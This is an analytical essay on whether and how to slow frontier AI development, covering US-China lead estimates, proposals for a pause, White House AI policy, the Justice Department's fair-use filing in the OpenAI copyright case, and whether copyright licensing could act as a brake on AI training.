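Thierer's test leaves room for such cases. Because he joins its terms with "or", a catastrophic harm can justify restriction even if it is improbable. The main difficulty is the requirement to "demonstrate" the harm, since an unprecedented disaster has no past examples. Requiring inventors to prove a technology safe before anyone tries it would be just as unreasonable, because safety evidence comes from trials. Thierer's default is therefore sensible for most inventions, but much weaker for those that could do irreversible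 harm to people who never agreed to the risk. For these, the useful question is whether developers can run the trials somewhere a failure can't spread.

### Handing the lead to a rival

The most common argument for speed in the AI debate is that China could otherwise take the lead. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. Even Amodei wrote in his September essay that if democracies slow down by more than US companies' lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

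The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the lead is six and a half months and China keeps its current pace. If American companies stopped completely, they would lose the lead in six and a half months. At half speed they would lose it in 13 months, but they would still have gained only six and a half months of delay, less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted.

This is a good reason not to slow down only if the rival is close. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then found a Chinese model released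 in June similar to an OpenAI model from the previous December.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found it widening, while an independent index shows it roughly constant. The Decoder also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a shrinking gap for open models, which anyone can download and which include most of China's best. The institute estimated that they were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind more recently. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

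Other reports describe almost no gap between American and Chinese AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said it had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent.

These percentages are easy to misread. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces the Stanford figure to Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464. On this kind of scale, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. Voters may also miss differences that appear only on very hard tasks. The lag in months is more relevant to how long the United States could slow down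 without losing its lead. Most estimates are between four and nine months. These estimates compare released models, so they may not reflect a lead that either side keeps private.

The argument also assumes that China would not slow down too. In September, China publicly called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, accused the companies of trying to keep their market dominance while they continued to expand. One expert told CNA in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

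This is some evidence that China would refuse, but rejecting a proposal from American executives differs from rejecting a reciprocal offer from the US government. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were about even, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centers were idle. If talks between Washington and Beijing produced a commitment that each side could check in this way, most of the argument from rivals would no longer apply while the commitment lasted.

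China's pace also depends partly on America's. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and Chinese developers could not keep up without American help. One form of help is distillation, training a model on the output of a better one. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the difference in computing power alone would put the United States about 13 months ahead, and that distillation without permission closes roughly half of that gap. (China's embassy called such accusations against the developer Moonshot "entirely unfounded".) If the estimate is right, slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they would have fewer advances to copy. Preventing this copying could double the American lead without speeding up American research.

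Finally, holding the lead must improve safety more than the time given up to keep it would have. There is some evidence that it matters who leads. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models it tested, and people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. If careful developers slow down and careless ones overtake them, the world may be in more danger.

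But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to regulating the pace. Anyone who argues for getting ahead first should be able to say how large a lead would be enough.

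The argument is strong against a two-year pause by the United States alone but weak against a short one. If every American company delayed its next model by six weeks, as Anthropic did, the delay would use up about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead.

### Powers that outlast their reason

Even a well-timed limit needs enforcement, and some opponents fear the enforcer more than the technology. Bostrom lists ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. Governments might build a strong control apparatus and drift toward totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI work from civilian companies to the military. A pause that officials present as brief could become permanent, which he calls a "permaban".

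A delay could become permanent without anyone intending a permanent ban. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When the launch date arrives, waiting seems reasonable, and it seems just as reasonable at the next one. The people in charge may always be too young and healthy to feel much urgency.

Companies can misuse such powers too. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so AI companies have asked for an exemption. Thayer calls the request "dubious". An exemption written for safety could also protect an agreement to keep prices high or shut out newcomers, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

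The obvious remedy is an expiry date, with a new vote required to extend the limit. Patents have something similar, since they lapse automatically. Legislators may still renew a limit out of habit, but they have to defend it in public. Bostrom is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, though that also means it can't last long.

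He lists what could happen without estimating how likely each outcome is. But Canada's margarine ban shows that a restriction can last for decades when an industry profits from it.

The fear of a permanent ban is also hard to reconcile with the argument about China. An opponent can reasonably raise either objection, but they apply to different policies. If foreign rivals would ignore any limit, a permanent worldwide ban is unlikely, and competition would press each government to lift its own restrictions. If a treaty were strict enough to stop everyone, rivals would no longer be a reason to race, but the work could not continue anywhere if the treaty outlived its purpose.

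### Findings that would change the answer

The most useful measurement is how much a year of delay improves safety. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. With the actual death rate in Bostrom's formula, waiting is worthwhile for people now alive if research lowers that risk by at least 6 percent a year in relative terms, from 10 percent to 9.4 percent. If developers took an extra year and their models still failed the same safety tests as often as before, someone who counts only present people should lean toward speed. Steady improvement on those tests would favor waiting. So would proof that existing models can produce new medicines, because fewer people would then die as a result of delaying frontier models.

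The best test of the American lead over China would be to cut off distillation and see whether the lead grows. If Chinese models stayed six months behind, the lead would be as fragile as Sacks suggested, and it would be riskier for the United States to slow down alone. If they fell a year or more behind, the United States could safely delay for longer.

The next serious AI accidents could strengthen or weaken the case for Thierer's principle. If developers caught a series of failures early and repaired them cheaply, that would support learning by trial and error. A failure that no one could stop from spreading would be strong evidence against relying on trial and error for AI.

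## Whether national goals call for speed

The US president has made leadership in AI a national goal, and the Constitution names progress as the purpose of patents and copyright. People who want AI to advance quickly can also argue that these goals require developing it as fast as possible, and that officials and judges should interpret the law accordingly. This can be called the accelerationist reading.

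### What the White House has asked for

Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump also told agencies to review their actions under President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, which Trump had revoked, and to undo any that hindered the new policy.

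That July, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with a statement by Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. The plan mainly proposed cutting regulation, building data centers and power supplies, and promoting American AI abroad. Trump soon applied the goal to copyright. According to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), he said that no country could have a successful AI program if it had to pay for every book and article. He called paying "not doable" and said China wasn't doing it.

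The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, was more careful about copyright. The administration believed that training AI on copyrighted works was legal, but it acknowledged arguments to the contrary and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies for payment without breaking antitrust law.

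On June 2, Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He refused to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation, but told officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory permits, and the safety accord that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29 is also voluntary.

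All of these documents favor speed, but none calls for the fastest possible development. That goal has to be inferred, and the Justice Department came closest to inferring it.

### The Justice Department's argument

The New York Times, other newspapers and many authors are suing OpenAI for using their work to train its models. On September 1, 2026, as the case approached the stage where a judge can rule without a trial, the Justice Department filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The filing appears to be the first time the US government has taken a side in the lawsuits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

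The department starts from the president's policy of AI dominance. It cites a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. It adds that foreign adversaries have similar ambitions. It concludes that any legal rule that makes it significantly harder to build a robust American AI industry threatens national security.

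The department also invokes the Progress Clause, arguing that a ruling against AI training would "severely hamper" progress because language models already help journalists write and scientists make discoveries. In 1975, the Supreme Court told judges to read the Copyright Act in light of its basic purpose when new technology makes the wording ambiguous. In 1991, it held that the primary objective of copyright is to promote progress, not to reward authors.

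Fair use connects this purpose to the lawsuit. It allows copying where a rigid application of copyright would stifle the creativity that copyright exists to encourage. The department argues that training uses articles for a very different purpose from the original one, and that the copies made for training don't replace the articles in the market. It then adds the benefits to the public, which the Supreme Court allowed judges to weigh in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a case about copied software code. It concludes that training is generally fair use. (The next section examines the court rulings on this question.)

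This argument depends little on the policy of dominance, since the points about purpose and markets would be just as strong without it. The policy could matter as a public benefit, but in the passage the department quotes, the Supreme Court asked whether the benefits were related to copyright's concern for creative expression, and military strength is not obviously related to that. The department replies that creative benefits "often overlap with national security interests", since language models can help officials analyze facts reported in newspapers. But that benefit has little to do with creativity.

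The department also makes the White House sound more certain than it was. It quotes the view in the framework that training "does not violate copyright laws" but leaves out the rest of the sentence, where the White House acknowledges the opposing arguments.

The department's clearest claim about speed is in a footnote. It takes no position on whether developers could afford or organize licenses for so many works. But even if paying wouldn't threaten the industry's existence, it argues, a requirement to pay "would at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that don't consistently respect US intellectual property. This is much weaker than Trump's claim that paying is "not doable". The department doesn't estimate how long the delay would be, and a two-week delay would matter far less to national security than a two-year one.

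Elsewhere it warns that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford the fees. That would hurt competition but slow frontier AI less, because large companies build most of the leading models.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag agrees with most of the filing but thinks the department missed a better argument. Licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but he doesn't believe it can work for the billions involved in training a frontier model. If he is right, developers couldn't get all the licenses they need even if they were willing to pay, and a license requirement could stop some training altogether.

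A federal statute lets the department send lawyers to represent the government's interests in other people's lawsuits, but the judge, Sidney Stein, is free to ignore the filing. Sag would be surprised if a court gave national policy as the reason for its interpretation of the fair use statute, but less surprised if judges took it into account without saying so.

The government is also divided. The US Copyright Office was more sympathetic to rights holders in a 2025 draft report. The department argues that courts owe the office's view no deference, citing a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The same reasoning would deny deference to the department's own view. Trump has tried to remove the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, but the Supreme Court left her in place in June 2026. She could now publish the report formally and give the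 plaintiffs more support, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*.

### Edward Lee's case for caution

The law professor Edward Lee (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, made a milder argument from the national interest. He noted that the president had made AI leadership a priority and that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. He said this "counsels caution" by courts, Congress and the states. In his view, judges should decide each case on its facts and avoid sweeping rulings, and Congress should wait for the courts before changing the law. He cited *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court gave rapid technological change as a reason to decide no more than necessary.

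Lee also argues that the Progress Clause values new technology as much as new creative works, so developing a better AI model counts as progress in itself. But he doesn't think all training is fair use. For example, a model that routinely reproduced the works it learned from might fail the test.

His argument supports small legal steps more than it supports speed. But in the testimony he applies it mainly to judges' statements that would hurt AI companies. One judge had suggested that copying pirated books could never be fair use, and another that most AI training is illegal because AI-written works could flood the market. The same caution should apply to a sweeping ruling that all training is fair use, which would also be hard to undo.

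Another difficulty with relying on a president's priorities is that they can change quickly. The Copyright Act stayed the same when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. If judges interpreted the act to suit the current executive order, the same copying could be legal under one president and illegal under the next. Trump's order of January 2025 doesn't claim authority over how courts interpret the act, since it states that it creates no legally enforceable rights.

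### A lead is relative, but speed is not

Even if the policy of dominance did bind judges and officials, it wouldn't require maximum speed. The White House order of January 2025 presents dominance as a way to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". These aims can conflict with speed. Releasing a model early might extend America's lead but make Americans less safe, if it made a catastrophe much more likely.

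Dominance is also relative to other countries. A treaty that delayed the United States and China equally would leave the American lead unchanged, and a delay for Chinese companies alone would lengthen it. A government can therefore protect its lead by slowing rivals, without speeding up its own companies.

The US government is already trying to slow AI in other countries for the sake of dominance. According to the White House summary of the AI Action Plan, the government should enforce its export controls on AI computing power more strictly and close loopholes in its controls on chipmaking.

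Copyright is a harder case because a US requirement to license training material would burden companies that train models in the United States but not those that train them in China. The department is right that this would weaken America's relative position, though it would still have to show by how much.

The goal of dominance also leaves open whether development, adoption or both should be fast. The White House summary of the plan states that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". Hospitals and factories could adopt existing models quickly while developers spent longer testing the next ones. A supporter of speed could answer that some uses, especially military ones, depend on having the newest model. That may be true of particular capabilities, but the supporter would have to show which ones.

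A better defense of the accelerationist reading is that nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, so the United States should extend it as far as possible. This makes sense if losing the lead even briefly would be disastrous and moving faster adds little danger. Those are factual claims that people on both sides dispute, and a president can't settle them by declaring a goal.

### Three meanings of progress

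Much of the legal argument depends on what "Progress" means in the Constitution. In the 1780s, "Science" meant knowledge in general, and the "useful Arts" meant roughly what people now call technology. Courts usually connect copyright with science and patents with the useful arts.

The department mostly treats progress as the development of new technology and the discoveries it makes possible. On this view, a rule that delays better AI models is a setback. But even on this view, a right to exclude may speed up more work than it holds back. Bessen and Maskin's models show that whether it does depends on the industry.

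Progress can also mean that people know more. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the Supreme Court understood the "Progress of Science" as the creation and spread of knowledge and learning. The legal scholar Malla Pollack had gone further in 2001, arguing that "progress" in the clause originally meant "spread". A language model can spread knowledge by explaining medicine to someone who has no doctor, but if it draws so many readers away from newspapers that they close, there will be less new reporting to learn from. The department's own sources mostly support this meaning of progress, because the fair use decisions it quotes are about public knowledge and creativity.

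Finally, progress can mean that people's lives improve. Delaying a dangerous technology could then count as progress, and so could speeding up a cure. This definition comes closest to the aims in Trump's order, but it is hard for courts to apply because judges would have to decide which inventions are good for humanity. Patent law now largely avoids that question by assuming that innovation is good.

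For copyright, the meaning based on knowledge has the best support in the case law. Under this meaning, AI companies have a serious argument because their models spread knowledge, but authors have one too. None of the three meanings implies a particular speed. Promoting progress means helping it along, which a country can do without going as fast as possible.

### How far the clause binds Congress

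The Supreme Court has said that the clause limits Congress, but it has rarely enforced the limit. In *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), a dispute over a patented plow clamp, it said that Congress can't expand patent rights without regard to the resulting innovation, advancement or social benefit. It invalidated the patent because the improvement was obvious, but it didn't strike down any law.

In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Court gave Congress much more freedom. Congress had extended copyright by 20 years, even for works that already existed. Eric Eldred, who published old books online, pointed out that a reward can't encourage an author to write a book that already exists. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It found that Congress had rational reasons for the extension, including matching the length of copyright in Europe, and that Congress could generally decide how to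 pursue the clause's goals.

In *Golan*, Congress had given copyright protection to foreign works that were previously free to use in the United States, so orchestras that had played some of Prokofiev's music for nothing now had to pay. The Court upheld this law too, by six votes to two, and went further by holding that a copyright law can promote progress without encouraging anyone to create new works.

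Congress can very probably make AI companies pay for training material, even if this slows them down, since it can make orchestras pay for music that used to be free. It would need a rational reason, such as helping authors earn a living. A law that expanded patents or copyright purely to obstruct AI would be harder to defend because of *Graham*. Its supporters could argue that preventing a disaster is a social benefit, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on such a law.

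Congress can also slow a technology without using the Progress Clause, mainly through its power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. In 1973, using authority from Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flights over land. The ban removed much of the potential market for supersonic airliners, but the Progress Clause did not prevent it.

Owning a patent doesn't exempt anyone from such rules. In the 1870s, Kentucky convicted the owner of a lamp oil patent of selling the oil after a state inspector had condemned it as unsafe. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Patterson v. Kentucky*, because the patent did not include a right to ignore the state's safety laws.

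It is less clear whether Congress could use its power over commerce to create a kind of exclusive right that the Progress Clause doesn't allow. A ban or a permit requirement avoids this problem because it creates no exclusive right, though it would still have to comply with the rest of the Constitution, including its protection of free speech.

### What legislators and judges may aim for

Congress may therefore set out to slow a technology. The Progress Clause doesn't forbid it, and a president can't take that power away by adopting a policy of dominance, but can veto the bill. Whether Congress should do it depends on how dangerous the technology is, what benefits would be lost and what other countries do. State legislatures are in a weaker position because a federal law could override theirs, and the White House framework asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

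A judge in a copyright case should not set out to slow AI. Congress gave judges four factors for deciding whether copying is fair, and none of them concerns whether a technology is advancing too fast. A judge who rejected fair use because she feared superintelligence would be making a decision that belongs to legislators, probably without hearing from any safety researchers.

For the same reason, a judge should not treat the president's wish to beat China as a reason to find copying fair. The Department of Justice wrote that any "wholesale rewriting of copyright principles" is a matter for the people and their elected representatives. It was criticizing the theory that AI-written works harm authors by flooding the market, but its own national security argument is open to the same objection. If the four fair use factors count against a company, a judge should rule against it even if that slows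 AI development.

Judges have a clearer basis for considering national interests when they choose a remedy, after finding infringement. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court required judges to consider the public interest before ordering a permanent injunction. The OpenAI case is being heard in New York, where the federal appeals court has applied the same approach to copyright. A judge there could decide that shutting down a widely used AI model would harm the public too much, and order the company to pay damages instead.

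## Requiring permission to train AI on copyrighted work

Since 2022, people on AI safety forums have suggested using copyright to slow AI down. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text and images, mostly without asking the owners. Proponents argue that if the law required a license for all of it, developers would have less to train on, models would improve more slowly, and safety researchers would have more time. One early proposal was to pay for artists' lawsuits against OpenAI over its image generator DALL-E 2, much as the investor Peter Thiel had secretly funded the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker. In a 2023 review of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also noted that having to license training data could slow it.

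Some supporters also wanted AI companies to share their profits with the people whose work trained the models. This aim conflicts with slowing AI, because when permission is easier to get, licensing pays more people but slows AI less.

Others on the forums objected that anyone who wants to ban these models should campaign for a ban openly. Language models first learn by imitating human writing, and some feared that developers left short of text by such a requirement might rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Some safety researchers consider this method more dangerous.

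### Collecting the material

A developer may copy protected work when it collects material, when it trains a model, and when the model answers a user. A license requirement would work differently at each stage.

The law is strictest about how AI companies collect training data, but those rules are also the easiest to obey. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on them without a license, but he refused to excuse its downloading of millions of books from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The company will pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each before fees. The settlement doesn't cover future copying or anything the models produce.

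At $20 each, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for less than $10 million, far less than the pirated copies cost it. The ruling therefore requires developers to pay a little for books and spend some time scanning them, but it gives authors no veto over training.

Website owners have more control because they can block the programs that collect pages. Many do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the programs that should stay away. By the end of 2023, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to research cited in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI argues that publishers who knew how to block its browsing tool and didn't do so gave it an implied license. If courts agree, not blocking the tool will count as permission, and OpenAI won't need to negotiate with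 those publishers over what the tool copied before they blocked it.

On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, revived a lawsuit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet over how OpenAI prepared its training material. The sites accuse OpenAI of using two programs that copied the main text of each article without the author's name or the copyright notice. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to remove such information intentionally if they have reason to know that this will help someone infringe copyright. A trial judge had dismissed the case because the sites hadn't shown any real harm. The appeals court held, by two votes to one, that unauthorized copying was enough harm to let them sue, even if OpenAI never shared the copies (Infobae, *Un tribunal de apelaciones reactivó la demanda de dos medios contra OpenAI*, 2026). The court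 didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether its copying was fair use.

The news outlets suing OpenAI want at least $2,500 per violation and the removal of their work from its training sets, according to TheWrap's *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. The demand for removal matters more for the speed of AI progress, because OpenAI couldn't satisfy it by paying.

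### Training

Letting copyright owners veto the use of their work in training would slow AI development the most, because the veto would apply before a model exists. US judges have not yet given owners that power over large language models.

In *Bartz*, the judge found training on books highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the original works. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but reluctantly. The 13 authors suing Meta had given him almost no evidence that AI-written books would flood the market and reduce their sales, a theory called market dilution. He thought such evidence would exist in many cases and companies would have to pay. The authors are still suing Meta for allegedly uploading copyrighted works through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

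The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points of law, to train a legal search tool. On September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, according to Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026). But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court said the case was not about generative AI. Ross's tool couldn't write new text and would compete directly with Westlaw, so the ruling is a weak precedent against ChatGPT.

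One part of the Third Circuit's ruling could still affect other cases. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the court took into account harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Chhabria had rejected a similar argument. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, every license an AI company signs will help prove that a market exists and that unlicensed copying damages it. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. He also thinks companies sign many of these deals to get access to material or avoid lawsuits, and that such deals don't establish a broader market.

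Ross is also the clearest example of copyright stopping an AI developer. The company shut down in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, because it couldn't pay for the lawsuit and keep operating.

Slow copyright litigation has not stopped OpenAI from training and releasing new models. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, and courts later combined that case with about a dozen others before Judge Stein. In September 2026, both sides asked him to rule without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders by November. NDTV's *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* reports that a ruling is not expected until 2027.

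The parties disagree most about harm to the market. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the company's models take facts and language patterns, which nobody owns, from articles, and that ChatGPT has not reduced traffic to the newspapers' websites. It also points out that two-thirds of the Times articles in the case appeared before 1981. The publishers answer that chatbots give readers what they used to visit news sites for. They cite an estimate that in June 2025 OpenAI collected 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google.

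Other judges may rule on fair use first. A hearing on the question is due on December 18 in a suit by authors against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that a judge in a case over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery".

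### Answering users

Copyright can also apply when a model repeats a protected work. This rarely happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the newspapers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies. The longest passages the two sides found were 29 and 43 words. A developer can reduce the number of copies further by filtering answers, so liability for them might change a product without delaying the next model.

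Chatbots that look up web pages are more exposed to copyright claims because they copy articles while answering. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training may be fair use, but that a chatbot that retrieves and reproduces copyrighted text should follow the source's license terms. Such a rule could make search features more expensive or less useful without restricting training.

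In September, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a claim about AI outputs. Programmers had accused GitHub and OpenAI of violating the DMCA when a coding assistant produced code like theirs without their copyright notices. According to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*, the court held that newly generated code had never carried a notice, so nobody had removed one. The programmers had dropped their claim about training data, which is closer to the claim the Second Circuit has now revived.

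### What 10.8 million articles would cost

Five groups of news publishers suing OpenAI have listed more than 10.8 million works, not including books. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts can connect only 6.3 million of the articles to training.

US law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The minimum for 10.8 million works is $8.1 billion. At the *Bartz* settlement's rate of $3,000 per work, the total would be $32.4 billion.

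The total depends on what counts as one work. The publishers want Stein to count each article, but he could instead count each newspaper issue. The Times alone lists 6,030,928 articles, published between 1928 and 2024. If it published one issue a day, those articles came from about 35,000 issues.

| Works counted | At $750 each | At $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All 10.8 million articles | $8.1 billion | $32.4 billion |
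| The 6.3 million that the publishers' experts connect to training | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion |
| The Times's 6.03 million articles | $4.5 billion | $18.1 billion |
| About 35,000 issues of the Times | $27 million | $106 million |

The $3,000 figure comes from pirated books. A court might think it far too high for some works in the case, such as a list of sports results from 1941, but it is more plausible for new journalism. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or about $4,000 each.

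AI companies invest much more than these amounts. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $650 billion in capital investment for the year, most of it for AI. At that rate, they would spend $8.1 billion in about four and a half days and $32.4 billion in 18 days. Paying would be harder for OpenAI than this comparison suggests, because it and Microsoft are the only defendants. If Stein counted articles and a jury awarded $30,000 for each, the total would be $324 billion, which could ruin OpenAI. The law allows any amount in between, so the outcome is very hard to predict.

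### Paying for the past and stopping the next model

Even a large fee for past copying may not slow AI development. Suppose a company owes $8 billion for earlier models and is deciding whether to spend $5 billion on a new one that should earn $9 billion. It owes the $8 billion either way, so the new model is still worth building. The debt delays the model only if the company can't raise the money for both. But if the company also had to pay $5 billion to license material for the new model, it would lose $1 billion by building it.

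Anthropic's settlement fits this pattern, since it moved money to authors and publishers without visibly slowing the company. In the month Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, it announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. Its models kept improving, and METR's estimate that the pace of improvement doubled in a year covers much of the period after the deal.

An injunction could slow the company more, because it would have to comply unless the owner agreed to a price. It might have to withdraw a model and train a replacement, which could take months and use computing power set aside for something new. As the previous section explained, a judge would first have to consider the public interest, and might order payment instead.

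The effect would also depend on how many copyright owners won such orders. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. If the 6.3 million news articles average 1,000 words, they would make up less than 0.1 percent of a collection that size. OpenAI could leave them all out of the training data for its next model and lose little except some knowledge of the news. An injunction for five groups of publishers would therefore mainly penalize existing products. It would slow frontier development only if it led many other owners to demand the same.

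Most copyright owners might rather be paid for training than forbid it. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed payment for 91.3 percent of the works in the Anthropic settlement, and the owners of only 1,802 works, fewer than 0.4 percent, had opted out. This suggests that many owners would use a veto to bargain for money. It doesn't prove that they would have allowed training if they could have forbidden it, because opting out only gave them the right to sue on their own.

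### How easier licensing weakens the brake

Lawmakers who want creators to be paid often look to the music industry. A radio station buys a license from a collecting society, which represents many songwriters and divides the money among them, so the station doesn't have to negotiate with each one. A similar society for training data would replace millions of negotiations with a few. The White House framework suggests collective bargaining, which would be a step in this direction.

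Collective licensing would remove most of the negotiating time. Owners could still refuse as a group, though a society that exists to collect fees has little reason to. But a group can demand a higher price than its members could get separately, so collective licensing might still slow the companies that can't afford it.

Compulsory licensing also removes the veto, as it does for patents. In the United States, once a song has been released, anyone may record a new version of it by paying a rate the government sets. If Congress applied this rule to AI training, copyright could slow AI only through the rate, which officials would control. A rate high enough to slow frontier AI would work much like a tax on training, though the money would go to copyright owners.

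Anyone who wants copyright to slow AI should therefore oppose the reforms that would make licensing fair and convenient. They will probably lose allies by doing so, because most writers and artists who support licensing want the system to work.

### Licensing the whole internet

The best-known objection is that licensing can't work at the scale of AI training. AI companies have signed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars with the Associated Press, News Corp, Reddit and others, but Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that such deals work only for large, concentrated rights holders.

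Suppose 11 trillion words of training text came from 100 million owners. If each agreement took only ten minutes, reaching them all would take about 8,000 people a year. A very rich company could hire that many people or give the job to AI agents. But nobody can get an answer from the owner of an abandoned blog or the author of an anonymous post. If the law required everyone's permission, developers would have to leave their work out.

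A rule that developers can't satisfy is close to a ban on training with unlicensed text, and that could slow AI more than any fee. For someone who wants AI to slow down, then, developers' inability to comply isn't an objection to the rule. It is harder to say how much worse a model would be without the unlicensed text.

In 2025, researchers working with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. They used it to train two small models, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. So a small model loses little without unlicensed text. Frontier models need more text than this. The Common Pile contains very roughly two trillion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. A shortage of permitted text would therefore affect the largest models most, which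 is what advocates of slowing want, but the companies that own those models are also the best able to buy text or find a substitute.

### Who could still afford to train

Critics of a license requirement often say it would favor the richest companies. The Wikimedia Foundation warns that if training isn't fair use, only the largest corporations and best-funded developers will be able to build AI, while many open-source developers will be shut out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief on OpenAI's side, has made the same argument for years. The Justice Department gave a similar warning in its filing.

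The Ross case supports them, since the cost of the lawsuit closed the startup, while OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic carried on through theirs. Even a strict veto would hurt some large companies less than others. Google and Meta hold enormous collections of their users' videos and posts, and their terms of service may already give them the permission they need.

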